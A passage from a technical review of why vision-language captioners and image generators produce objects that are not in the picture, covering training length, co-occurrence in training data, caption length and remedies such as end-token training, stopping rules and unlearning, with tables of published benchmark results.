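| 10 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 7% |

The false chair reading rises and then falls during training. Stopping very early would keep it small, but only because the layer would have barely learned to detect tables either. Relative to the table reading, the false chair reading is largest at the start. The example assumes that the layer has enough capacity to represent both concepts separately and that some pictures show a table without chairs. When the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues lacked that capacity, linked concepts could stay merged no matter how long training lasted.

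Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, observed a similar order in small diffusion models. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, 2,048 of each, and asked for small blue circles at different points during training. Every small circle in the training data was red, so the data deliberately linked size with colour. The prompts were lists of numbers rather than sentences.

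Early in training, the models responded to this unfamiliar request with something close to a familiar kind of circle. Which kind depended on what Park and colleagues call the concept signal:

σᵢ = | ∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ |

Here z is the list of concept values, G turns them into a picture, and σᵢ measures how much the picture changes when concept i changes. Models learned concepts with a stronger signal sooner. When size had the stronger signal, they first drew circles of the right size in red, the colour that had always gone with small circles, and later drew them in the correct blue. Park and colleagues conclude that a text-to-image model stopped early may treat a new combination as the nearest one it has learned.

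The models relied on the planted association at first and overcame it later, which is good evidence against the claim that less training means less entanglement. However, the pictures were very simple, and the error measured was the wrong colour on a requested object, not an extra object.

The models could also separate the two concepts before they did so in response to ordinary prompts. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. But when Park and colleagues exaggerated the colour in the prompt or edited the model's internal state, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Testing only with ordinary prompts can therefore make a model look more entangled than it is.

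More training was not always enough for a model to produce a combination missing from its training data. In an experiment with CelebA face photographs, the training data included no women with hats. After two million steps, requests for a woman with a hat still produced mostly women without hats, although editing the model's internal state produced the hats from around 500,000 steps.

A distant bird covers few pixels, so its concept signal is weak, and a generator may learn to draw it only late in training. Stopping training before then would prevent unrequested birds from appearing with airplanes, but the generator would probably also fail to draw small birds when a user asked for them. This would fit the claimed loss of detail, but entanglement would not have been reduced.

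### Captions that never separate the concepts

Longer training can't separate two concepts if the captions don't distinguish them. Park and colleagues tested this by training a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, with the word "red" removed from some of the red triangles' captions. They then asked it for a blue triangle. The model drew one when every caption was complete. As they removed the word from more captions, the triangle turned purple and finally red.

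They compare birds that appear in airplane pictures but not in the captions to the redness of strawberries. People rarely write "red strawberry", so a model can learn redness as part of what "strawberry" means, and one recent generator drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

Missing words also slowed learning, which makes early stopping riskier. When half the training prompts were incomplete, the model in three of five runs couldn't draw a blue triangle from a normal prompt after 2,000 steps. With exaggerated prompts, it could in all five runs after about 1,000 steps. In the simplified equation that Park and colleagues fit to these results, the colour the model approaches during training shifts towards red in proportion to the share of incomplete prompts. The stopping point affects only how close the model gets to that colour.

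### Fluent language before the picture

Captioning models may also learn associations early. Rohrbach and colleagues followed one of their captioning models, FC, through training and compared its errors with the predictions of a text-only model and an image-only model. The errors were closer to the text-only model's predictions at the beginning of training and to the image-only model's towards the end. The researchers infer that captioning models learn to write fluently before they learn to use the picture.

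If so, stopping early would leave a model that relies more on which words usually go together. But the comparison doesn't count the errors at each point; it only describes what kind they were. A model could make few errors early in training, nearly all of them based on language, and many more later. FC was the simplest model in the study and received the picture only once, before writing the first word. Models that can use the picture at every word may learn in a different order.

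Research on image classifiers gives another reason to be cautious about stopping early. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared over water. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a classifier handled worst. Early stopping helped when combined with a training method that prioritises the group with the highest error. With ordinary training, which minimises the average error, early stopping left the classifier less accurate on the rare combinations than longer training did. The average error falls quickly once a classifier uses the background, because the background gives the right answer for most pictures. The classifier has only a few exceptions from which to learn to classify the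 remaining pictures, and it may not have done so by the time training stops.

These are binary classifiers, so the result doesn't apply directly to captioning. It does show that early stopping can have opposite effects depending on the training objective.

### When diffusion models begin to memorise

The best recent evidence for early stopping concerns memorisation, in which an image generator reproduces its training pictures. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. They counted a generated picture as memorised if its distance from the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

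In their main series of models, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorisation began later, at a point proportional to the number of training pictures n:

steps before memorisation ≈ 300 × n

With 1,000 training pictures, memorisation starts after about 300,000 steps, and with 32,768 it starts after nearly 10 million. Between the point of best quality and the start of memorisation, the model produces its best pictures without copying. With fewer than about 330 training pictures, the formula puts the start of memorisation before the point of best quality, so no stopping time gives the best quality without copying. Larger networks reached both points sooner and in the same proportion, so network size hardly affects this minimum, at least from 1 million to 16 million parameters. Memorisation never begins when there are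 too many pictures for the network to store, a much larger number that depends on the network.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that models with larger training sets memorised later even when every training step used the whole set, so that all the models had seen each of their pictures equally often. How often a model sees each picture therefore does not explain the delay. They explain it by the order in which networks learn. A network first fits the broad shape of the data, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces. The sharp details that belong to particular training pictures take longer to learn, and that time grows with the number of pictures. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn each part of the pattern is the inverse of how much the data vary along it, the same rule as for the table and the chair.

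Stopping training early within this window does not reduce measured image quality, which suggests that less training does not always mean less detail. However, quality was measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance on tiny greyscale images of faces, which have little detail to lose.

A generator can also avoid memorisation without reducing co-occurrence. In the invented training set used earlier, a generator that has memorised every picture and reproduces each equally often draws birds in 10% of its airplane pictures. One that has learned the true pattern draws them just as often, but its birds are not copies.

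Stopping training earlier matters more for particular prompts. If the only training picture captioned "a seaplane landing at dusk" shows birds, a generator that has memorised it will draw birds whenever it gets that prompt. A generator stopped earlier would rely on other pictures of seaplanes and sunsets. Small collections have a similar problem. If 10% of airplane pictures contain birds, a random sample of 20 still has about a 13% chance of including four or more with birds, so that birds appear at least twice as often as they should. A generator that memorises that sample would draw birds too often.

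*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) provides some evidence that training on less data increases hallucinations. On an artificial dataset of shapes, an ordinary diffusion model produced what the paper counts as hallucinations in 29.5% of its pictures when trained on all the data. The rate was 55.2% with three-quarters of the data, 57.2% with half and 89.7% with a quarter. Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a perfect copy of a valid training picture would not be a hallucination. A smaller sample may teach the model less about which shapes can go together. The experiment did not vary the length of training.

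### Instruction tuning of a vision-language model

LLaVA-1.5 makes up objects in about half of its long captions, and its standard training covers the data only once. In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested whether one pass, or epoch, was enough. They trained versions of the 7B model for one to three epochs, skipping the separate first stage for the projector because it had made no useful difference. The table shows the scores on three sets of questions about pictures: VQAv2, GQA (which focuses on spatial reasoning) and TextVQA.

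| Epochs | VQAv2 | GQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 62.6% | 44.5% |
| 1.25 | 77.3% | 62.7% | 45.4% |
| 1.5 | 77.5% | 62.8% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 63.5% | 46.1% |
| 3 | 77.2% | 63.0% | 45.7% |

The gains on these tests are small, but tasks that require locating an object improved more. Averaged over all twelve tests in the study, two epochs were significantly better than one (p = 0.005), and a third brought no further gain. Scores on VizWiz, which includes questions that can't be answered from the picture, showed no clear trend. They were 54.3% after one epoch, 57.3% after 1.25, 55.2% after two and 56.2% after three.

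POPE is also one of the twelve tests, but the average score can improve while the POPE score gets worse, and yes-or-no answers can't show how much detail a caption contains. The study suggests that the standard LLaVA-1.5 is undertrained. By the definition used here, it already counts as stopped early, and it still makes up many objects.

Training for too long on narrow data is a separate problem. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the original LLaVA on one collection of labelled pictures at a time and tested it on the others after each of three epochs. The collections were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and three sets of object pictures. After training on the digits, the model described a picture of an airplane as "The airplane is 8". After training on the other sets, it called an airplane a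 butterfly or an aircraft carrier.

The effect depended on which parts of the model they trained. When they adjusted only the projector, one epoch on a set of object pictures improved results on the other object sets, but those results declined in the second and third epochs, so stopping early would have helped. When they also adjusted the language model, performance on the other sets had already dropped sharply after one epoch.

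These errors have little to do with co-occurrence, since the digit 8 doesn't appear with airplanes in photographs. The model had learned to answer from a short list of labels and kept using it when the question changed. Zhai and colleagues also measured whether the model named the right class, not whether it added absent objects to a description. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 seemed to make more errors on pictures it had trained on. This might be another sign of overfitting, but they didn't vary the length of training.

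### Whether detail and made-up objects have to rise together

The claim assumes that a model gains detail and made-up objects together. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, tested something close to this assumption while keeping the length of training fixed at two epochs. For each token in a training caption, they compared its probability given the picture, p, with its probability given a very noisy version of the picture, p′:

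visual dependence = (p − p′) / max(p, p′)

A value near 1 means that the token depends on the picture, a value near 0 means that the picture makes little difference, and a negative value means that the token is more likely without a clear picture. In one version of training, they gave more weight to the tokens that depend on the picture. Each cell shows the result of ordinary training and then of this version:

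| Model and training data | CHAIR-s | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, detailed descriptions | 54.2% → 56.8% | 78.3% → 78.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mixed instructions | 57.0% → 52.2% | 78.7% → 79.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, detailed descriptions | 54.6% → 52.4% | 77.3% → 77.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B, detailed descriptions | 51.0% → 52.8% | 76.3% → 79.1% |
| Bunny-8B, detailed descriptions | 44.4% → 44.0% | 74.4% → 75.9% |

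Shen and colleagues conclude that emphasising these tokens increases both recall and made-up objects. Recall rose in all five comparisons, but CHAIR-s rose in only two and fell in three. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Average caption length hardly changed, so the models didn't gain recall by writing more. These results give little support to the idea that more detail must bring more made-up objects.

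The training objective may matter more than the length of training. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning models trained in the ordinary way with versions trained to maximise CIDEr, the similarity score that can favour captions with made-up objects. A made-up object appeared in 8.4% of TopDown's captions after ordinary training and in 13.6% after CIDEr training. For another model, rewarding captions that were hard to distinguish from human ones lowered the share from 10.7% to 8.2%.

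Extra training aimed directly at the error can reduce it considerably. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in three further stages, using progressively harder examples. The share of its responses with a made-up object fell from 56.0% to 29.1% after the first stage, 26.5% after the second and 21.4% after the third. The 13B version also improved at every stage. These figures don't include recall, so the models may also have mentioned fewer real objects, but they do show that more training doesn't always make the error worse.

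### Fine-tuning an image generator on a few pictures

Anderson's claim is most convincing for fine-tuning on a few pictures. DreamBooth, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, teaches an image generator to draw a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from about three to five photographs. The prompt uses a rare word to refer to the dog. Many users do the same with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

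Suppose all five photographs show the dog on a red sofa. The generator could already draw dogs without sofas, but nothing in the new data separates this dog from this sofa. Further training can therefore strengthen the association, and it provides no examples that would weaken it. The DreamBooth researchers describe similar failures, in which the model reproduces the setting of the original photographs or fails to place the subject in the requested one. Five pictures are also far below the minimum of about 330 in the experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues. Those experiments trained models from scratch on small images of faces, so the number is a poor guide to how many steps fine-tuning should take, but it fits the general experience that very small sets lead to early memorisation.

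Evaluations of such methods score likeness by comparing generated pictures with the photographs, and prompt-following by comparing them with the prompt. These scores can conflict, because a perfect copy of the dog on its sofa scores high on likeness even if the prompt asked for a beach. To limit overfitting, DreamBooth also trains on pictures of ordinary dogs that the generator made before fine-tuning. Its developers found that this made the results more varied but slightly reduced their likeness. They changed the training data rather than the number of steps, so this is only indirect evidence about early stopping.

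How good a bargain early stopping offers depends on whether the generator learns the dog or the sofa faster. Suppose each association approaches its full strength as 1 − e^(−rt), where r is its learning rate, and the user stops when the likeness reaches 90%:

| Relative speed of learning | Strength of the sofa association at 90% likeness |
|---|---|
| Dog three times as fast as sofa | 54% |
| Both equally fast | 90% |
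| Sofa three times as fast as dog | 99.9% |

Park and colleagues' concept signal suggests that stopping training early will sometimes work badly. A sofa that fills most of the picture affects more pixels than the markings on the dog's face, so the generator may learn the sofa first. Stopping early would then lose the dog's distinctive markings but keep the sofa. Using photographs with different backgrounds would avoid the problem without making the generated dog look less like the real one. Captions that mention the sofa might also work, since complete prompts helped Park's models keep colour and shape apart.

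### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies measures both made-up objects in captions and recall throughout training, and none counts unrequested objects as a text-to-image model trains. Rohrbach and colleagues tracked the kind of error but not its frequency, and Park and colleagues tracked colour, size and shape.

The experiment would need only modest computing power for captions. Karamcheti and colleagues report training a 7B model in under nine hours on eight A100 processors. Researchers could train LLaVA-1.5 for a tenth of an epoch, a quarter, a half, and one, two and three epochs, with several random seeds for each. Each length would need its own run, because the usual recipe gradually lowers the learning rate to near zero, so a copy saved halfway through a longer run differs from a model whose training was planned to end there.

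At each length, the researchers would measure CHAIR-i and recall on pictures the model had never seen. They would also need to compare captions that name the same number of objects, because a barely trained model may write very little. To isolate the effect of co-occurrence, they could ask the model about absent objects that are equally common in the training data but differ in how strongly they are associated with the objects in the picture. The gap in false detections between strongly and weakly associated objects should grow with training if Anderson is right, and shrink if models learn associations first and exceptions later.

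With 500 pictures, a common size for CHAIR tests, the difference between two independent rates near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Reliably detecting a real difference of 3 points would require more than 4,000 pictures for each length of training, or somewhat fewer if every model described the same ones.

For image generators, researchers could run the planted-letter experiment suggested earlier, using Zheng and colleagues' clips, and test the model at several points in training. At each point, they would count the unrequested Bs, then ask for a B to check whether the model could draw one. The second request is needed because a model that can't yet draw a B will never add one by mistake.

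## Whether shorter captions reduce the error, and what they leave out

Shortening captions is a simpler remedy than shortening training. If LLaVA-1.5 had ended its airplane caption after the first paragraph, it would not have mentioned the birds.

Longer captions contain more errors. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, makes up objects around ten times as often in long captions as in short ones. *HalluCXR* (2026) found a similar pattern in what several models, including Gemini 3 Flash, wrote about chest X-rays. Their answers averaged 1,297 characters when they contained made-up content and 402 when they didn't.

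Shorter captions contain fewer errors partly because they name fewer objects. Suppose each object a model names has a 5% chance of being absent from the picture, independently of the others. The probability that a caption with n objects contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10% for two objects and 40% for ten. CHAIR-s would rise fourfold between these two lengths, while CHAIR-i would stay at 5%. Shortening captions lowers the error rate per object only if the objects named later in a caption are more likely to be absent than those named earlier.

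### Why made-up objects come late

A caption usually begins with the most obvious things in the picture. As it gets longer, fewer visible objects are left to name, and the language prior has more text to predict from. A model that keeps writing must repeat itself, comment on the mood or name something it can barely see. A phrase such as "there are several" then commits it to naming another object, as in the airplane caption.

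Training encourages models to keep writing. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue in *Less is More* that many training captions contain more detail than the model can make out. They found that as LLaVA trained on such captions, it became less likely to predict an ending even where the training captions ended.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, plotted where real and made-up objects appear in captions for 300 COCO images. As a caption goes on, real objects become rarer and made-up ones more common. Both become rarer in roughly the last 10% of the text, where captions tend to end with general remarks about the atmosphere.

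The two curves are scaled separately, so a higher curve for made-up objects doesn't mean that most objects at that point are made up. Suppose 15% of all mentions are made up, which is close to LLaVA-1.5's usual rate. Where the made-up curve is twice as high as the real one, made-up objects account for 0.15 × 2 / (0.15 × 2 + 0.85), or 26%, of mentions. Ending the caption at that point would also lose the real objects there, which are still the majority.

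In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (ICCV 2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues measured how well position alone identifies a made-up object. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 COCO images, a randomly chosen made-up object came later than a randomly chosen real one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat had almost the same result.

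The very end of the caption is an exception. A detector that flags objects from the end of the caption backwards, stopping once it has wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones, catches only 4.3% of LLaVA's made-up objects, slightly fewer than random flagging would. This agrees with the drop that Peng and colleagues observed in the last 10% of the text. Trimming only the closing remarks would therefore remove few errors.

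### Removing one made-up object early

Peng and colleagues also tested whether an early error leads to later ones. They had the model write five versions of the second sentence and used an object detector to check the objects in each. They kept a version with no made-up objects and let the model continue as usual. The later sentences contained fewer made-up objects and more real ones than those in ordinary captions. Intervening at the third sentence had a similar effect.

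This is better evidence that one error promotes others than the position curves are, because the researchers changed the text and observed what followed. But some of the prevented errors may have been repeat mentions of the same object, such as the birds in the last sentence of the airplane caption. The replacement sentence could also have helped by steering the caption towards something clearly visible. A useful control would replace the second sentence with another version that still contains a made-up object.

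Peng and colleagues' curves show that made-up objects mostly emerge late in the text, although they write in their summary that most emerge early. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that an early made-up object makes later ones more likely.

Checking every sentence in this way reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a made-up object from 52.7% to 33.5% on Object HalBench, a captioning benchmark. This method is slow because the model has to write several versions of each sentence. Peng and colleagues therefore developed SENTINEL, which trains the model in advance to prefer accurate sentences. They collected about 8,600 pairs of possible next sentences, one with a made-up object and one without, and used them to train the model. The share of responses with a made-up object fell to 4.3%.

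The final rate also depended on the text before each pair. It was 4.3% when the training examples began with accurate sentences, 8.6% when they began with the model's ordinary text, and 14.3% when they began with sentences containing made-up objects. These rates don't measure how many real objects the captions mention, so they can't show how much detail was lost in reducing the error.

### Whether length or context is the cause

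By the later sentences of a long caption, the model has already named most of what it can recognise. Zheng and colleagues asked whether errors increase because of this change in context or because of length itself.

They tested this in two ways on LLaVA-1.5. In one experiment, they cropped 50 COCO images to a central square with about a third of the original area and relabelled the objects. In the other, they added two sentences describing the picture to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes left the model less to describe, and both made errors appear earlier in the response.

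The added sentences also made the prompt longer. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* controls for this in its appendix by using four sentences in every prompt. Zero, one or two of them described the picture, and the rest were filler. Errors came earlier when more of the sentences described the picture.

This is good evidence that response length alone does not determine where errors begin. However, the experiment measures the relative position of errors, not their number. If the prompt already covers the obvious objects, the response can skip them, and its made-up objects will come earlier even if there are no more of them. The prompts with descriptions also asked for "other details", while the plain prompt did not, so the fairest comparison is between prompts with one descriptive sentence and prompts with two.

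Zheng and colleagues also found that when LLaVA names a real object, its attention concentrates on the relevant part of the picture. For made-up objects, attention is more scattered, and two made-up objects in one caption tend to have similar attention patterns. The researchers suggest that the model is producing text that stays on topic and avoids repetition, but has detected nothing new to describe.

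They used this similarity to detect errors. When the model finished a caption, they made it continue from "There is also", which forced it to name another object. They then compared that object's attention pattern with those of the objects already in the caption. The score ranked an object LLaVA had made up above a real one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for a score based on position. Counting how often the forced object is absent from the image would also help show whether opening words like these cause errors or only accompany them.

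Many made-up objects recur when the prompt is worded differently, which suggests that the errors depend on the picture and are not random slips that accumulate with length. Zheng and colleagues gave each model five different prompts for the same image and found that, on average, only about 30% of made-up mentions involved an object that appeared in just one response. This figure counts an object once for every response that contains it. If each object counts only once, the share rises to between about 46% and 68%. Co-occurrence would produce this recurrence, but so would a shape that the model consistently mistakes for something else.

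If context matters more than length, it should be possible to reduce errors without shortening captions. HalTrapper, a method from Zheng and colleagues, does this. It identifies objects the model may make up by using the test above and by asking the model to imagine what lies outside the frame. It then lowers the scores of words that become more likely when those objects are added to the input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-s fell from 52.2% to 41.6% and CHAIR-i from 14.6% to 11.9%, while average caption length (100.8 to 100.0) and recall (80.3% to 80.1%) hardly changed.

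*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) reports a similar result from further training. The further-trained LLaVA-NeXT made fewer errors at 80% of the maximum response length than the original did at 40%. Both models made more errors as their responses grew, so length is still useful for predicting errors, but length alone doesn't determine the error rate.

### Training a model to end its captions sooner

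At every step of a reply, a model chooses between adding another word and ending the reply with a special end token. Yue and colleagues studied how LLaVA-1.5-7B makes this choice. The model became more likely to stop when they added noise to the picture, and less likely when they added a second picture or hid the first 30 tokens of the caption. They conclude that the model compares what it has written with what it can see, and stops when little remains to describe.

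They argue that ordinary training interferes with this ability. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to ending the caption, but the training caption goes on to mention a distant boat. Training then lowers the score of the end token, even though the model may be unable to see the boat. To avoid this, Yue and colleagues leave the end token out of the calculation wherever the training caption continues:

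p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over every token j except the end token

Here z_w is the score of the correct next word. At the end of the training caption, the usual formula applies, so the model still learns to stop.

This change only removes pressure to continue, so it would shorten captions even if the model could not detect what was in the image. Yue and colleagues compared it with two cruder methods, one that cut off the end of each caption and one that raised the score of the end token as the caption grew. Both reduced errors, but they either reduced them less than the new formula did or left out more real objects. Further training with the ordinary formula left the error rate near its original level, so the improvement came from the new formula rather than the extra training.

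| Model | Average length | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 100.6 → 76.2 | 50.0% → 36.8% | 15.4% → 11.3% | 77.1% → 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 100.9 → 85.1 | 47.2% → 36.8% | 13.0% → 11.4% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| LLaVA, 7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2, 7B | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

The first row is for training on the full set of instructions, and the others are for a smaller set of detailed captions.

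These figures allow a rough estimate of what the shorter captions left out. If CHAIR-i is i, a caption contains i/(1 − i) made-up objects for every real one. Multiplying this by recall gives the ratio of made-up objects to real objects in the pictures. For the 7B LLaVA-1.5, this ratio falls from 14.0% to 9.5%, while recall falls by 2.8 points, so the shorter captions dropped about 1.6 made-up objects for every real one. For the original LLaVA, they dropped only about one made-up object for every four or five real ones. The estimate is rough because CHAIR-i counts repeated mentions and recall does not.

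The difference between the two models makes sense if the original LLaVA's captions were already short. Cutting them further removed mentions of objects that were in the image. In LLaVA-1.5, length fell by 24% but recall by less than 4%, so most of the lost text did not introduce a new object from COCO's list. That text may have included repetition and remarks about the mood, but also accurate details about colours, actions or unlisted objects, which recall doesn't measure.

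Yue and colleagues also tried removing training examples that discourage the model from stopping. Removing the 20% that most discouraged stopping lowered the original LLaVA's CHAIR-s from 35.4% to 27.0% and its recall from 64.8% to 58.9%. Removing the 20% that least discouraged stopping raised CHAIR-s to 46.6% and recall to 68.6%. It also raised average caption length from 57.8 to 100.6, although the training captions were almost as long as before. Individual results are noisy, since removing a random 20% also lengthened the captions, to 68.9.

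### Stopping when the picture has little influence

A caption can also end according to a rule applied while the model is writing. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, base such a rule on how strongly the picture influences the next token. They estimate this influence from gradients, which measure how much the scores would change if an input changed slightly:

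visual influence ratio = V / (V + Q + T)

V is the total influence of the image vectors, Q is that of the prompt, and T is that of the text already written. The caption ends when the ratio falls below a threshold, so a busy picture can have a longer caption than a simple one.

The rule as printed checks the ratio just after the end token, where ordinary decoding has already stopped. The shorter captions in the results suggest that the program checks it at the end of each sentence instead. The thresholds also range from 2.5% for mPLUG-Owl2 to 25% for InstructBLIP, so the rule needs adjusting for each model.

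Wang and colleagues combine the rule with two other changes that strengthen the influence of the picture. The table shows the effect of adding the stopping rule to those changes:

| Model | Average length | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 95.5 → 85.0 | 46.2% → 41.0% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 79.4% → 77.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 105.7 → 93.9 | 53.2% → 47.4% | 14.0% → 13.4% | 74.6% → 72.3% |
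| mPLUG-Owl2 | 95.5 → 83.5 | 52.3% → 45.0% | 14.2% → 12.4% | 78.0% → 74.9% |

CHAIR-s falls by 5 to 7 points, but CHAIR-i falls by less than a point in two of the three models. By the same rough estimate, LLaVA-1.5 left out about one made-up object for every three real ones. In that model, the other two changes had already lowered CHAIR-i from 13.4% to 11.3% while slightly raising recall, so most of the improvement in accuracy per object came from those changes rather than from stopping sooner.

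### Weighing made-up objects against missed ones

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that a method can improve either CHAIR or recall just by changing how much the model writes. The general form of Shi and colleagues' combined score, HAR, has an adjustable weight b for this trade-off:

HAR = (1 + b²)qr / (b²q + r)

As before, q is 1 minus the hallucination rate and r is recall. A b above 1 gives more weight to recall than to avoiding made-up objects, and a b below 1 does the reverse.

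Shi and colleagues misplace a bracket in the top of the fraction, printing it as (1 + b²rq). For the ordinary LLaVA-1.5, with q = 0.665 and r = 0.81, their printed version gives 1.04 at b = 1, although the score should stay between 0 and 1. The form above gives 0.7304, the value in their results.

Suppose a cautious captioner has q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, and a thorough one has q = 0.5 and r = 0.8.

| Captioner | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
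|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.71 | 0.615 | 0.54 |
| Thorough | 0.54 | 0.615 | 0.71 |

The two tie at b = 1, but which is better depends on what the user needs. Someone searching an archive for every picture with a bird would prefer the thorough one, because they can easily discard a false match but may never find a picture the search missed. A blind person who relies on captions may prefer the cautious one, since they can't check whether the birds are there.

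The choice of hallucination rate matters too. Shi and colleagues use the average of CHAIR-s and CHAIR-i, and CHAIR-s favours captions that mention fewer objects. The next table applies the score to the published results of several methods, first with their average and then with CHAIR-i alone:

| Method and model | Average rate, b = 1 | Average rate, b = 2 | CHAIR-i only, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
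| New end-token training, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.719 → 0.751 | 0.749 → 0.746 | 0.807 → 0.809 |
| New end-token training, original LLaVA-7B | 0.697 → 0.666 | 0.667 → 0.606 | 0.740 → 0.689 |
| Stopping rule, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.751 → 0.756 | 0.776 → 0.766 | 0.838 → 0.828 |
| HalTrapper, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.728 → 0.765 | 0.771 → 0.786 | 0.828 → 0.839 |
| Shi and colleagues' editing, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.736 → 0.738 | 0.678 → 0.650 | 0.764 → 0.743 |

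Only HalTrapper, which leaves caption length almost unchanged, improves all three scores. The methods that end captions sooner do well only when the score gives enough weight to avoiding errors. In the last row, Shi and colleagues' editing cut LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIR-s from 22.4% to 6.6%, but shortened the captions by 29% and lowered recall from 64.4% to 60.2%. The balanced score barely changed, but the score at b = 0.5 would have risen from 0.805 to 0.853, a clear improvement for a user who cares most about avoiding made-up objects.

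## Changing the data, the weights or the decoding to weaken the association

If co-occurrence causes made-up objects, weakening a learned association should reduce them, and it should help most with objects that often accompany what the picture shows. A remedy that works equally well on random objects may be useful, but it is weak evidence that co-occurrence is the cause. The *Causal-LLaVA* modules failed this test because they helped slightly less on POPE's adversarial questions than on its popular ones.

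Accuracy on POPE can't settle the matter, because it also rises when a model recognises more real objects. But POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so the false-detection rate follows from other scores:

false detections = recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy

If a study gives F1 instead of recall, recall is F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1). The POPE false-detection rates for the remedies below come from these formulas, not directly from the papers.

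### Rebalancing the training data

The most direct remedy is to change how often two objects appear together. In the invented training set of one million pictures, 10,000 show airplanes, 20,000 show birds and 1,000 show both. Any of these changes would bring the PMI of the pair down to 0:

| Change | Pictures needed |
|---|---|
| Insert birds into pictures without airplanes | 80,000 |
| Add new airplane pictures without birds | about 42,000 |
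| Remove the birds from airplane pictures | about 810 |

Removing objects takes far fewer edits than adding them. But every edit also changes how often the bird appears with everything else in the picture, and COCO alone has thousands of object pairs. Researchers therefore focus on pairs that are likely to cause errors. *HalluciDoctor*, an early example from 2024, removed made-up objects from machine-written training answers, then added edited pictures showing objects in unusual combinations.

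A program that inserts rare pairings into pictures needs an object that seldom appears in the scene and an image generator that can blend it in, as when Xu and colleagues replaced a skier with a bear. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) avoids insertion. One version of its method, PURGE, looks for rare pairings in existing photographs. It applies the procedure of Hosseini and colleagues to COCO's training pictures to find the cue that most affects the model's answers about each object. For boats, the cue might be water, so the useful pictures would show boats without water or water without boats.

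Other versions of PURGE remove the object. The inpainting procedure removes only objects that cover 1.5% to 20% of the picture, lie away from its edges and barely overlap anything else. It widens the object's outline slightly so that no rim remains, and an inpainting program called LaMa fills the hole from the surroundings. If the colours around the hole change too much, the procedure discards the picture. Filling the hole avoids the black rectangles that mark edited pictures in POPEv2.

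The edits do not always remove the object. In one of the edited collections, a separate detector confirmed that the object was gone from only 80% of the pictures, although the researchers found no faults in the 10% of their data they checked by hand. In some of the remaining pictures, the detector may have inferred the object from its surroundings, as vision-language models do. Where the object is in fact still there, the model learns to deny something visible.

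A simple classifier shows the effect of choosing the data most clearly. On the waterbird and landbird pictures of Sagawa and colleagues, a pretrained CLIP model got only 44.9% right in the hardest combination of bird and background. Ordinary fine-tuning on data derived from these pictures raised this to 77.1%, but average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.3%. PURGE's unlearning reached 79.6% and kept the average at 90.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the gain on rare combinations, and the main advantage of unlearning was that it preserved average accuracy.

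### Unlearning made-up phrases in the output layer

Unlearning lowers the probability of chosen outputs in a trained model. Li and colleagues attribute made-up objects to the output layer, so their unlearning method, Obliviate, retrains only that layer. They had each model describe pictures from LLaVA's training data and compared the objects in its captions with those in the training captions. They then extracted the phrase around each made-up object, including lead-in words such as "the room also contains a", because the caption has to name something after them.

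Training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(correct reply) + α × Σ log p(made-up phrase)

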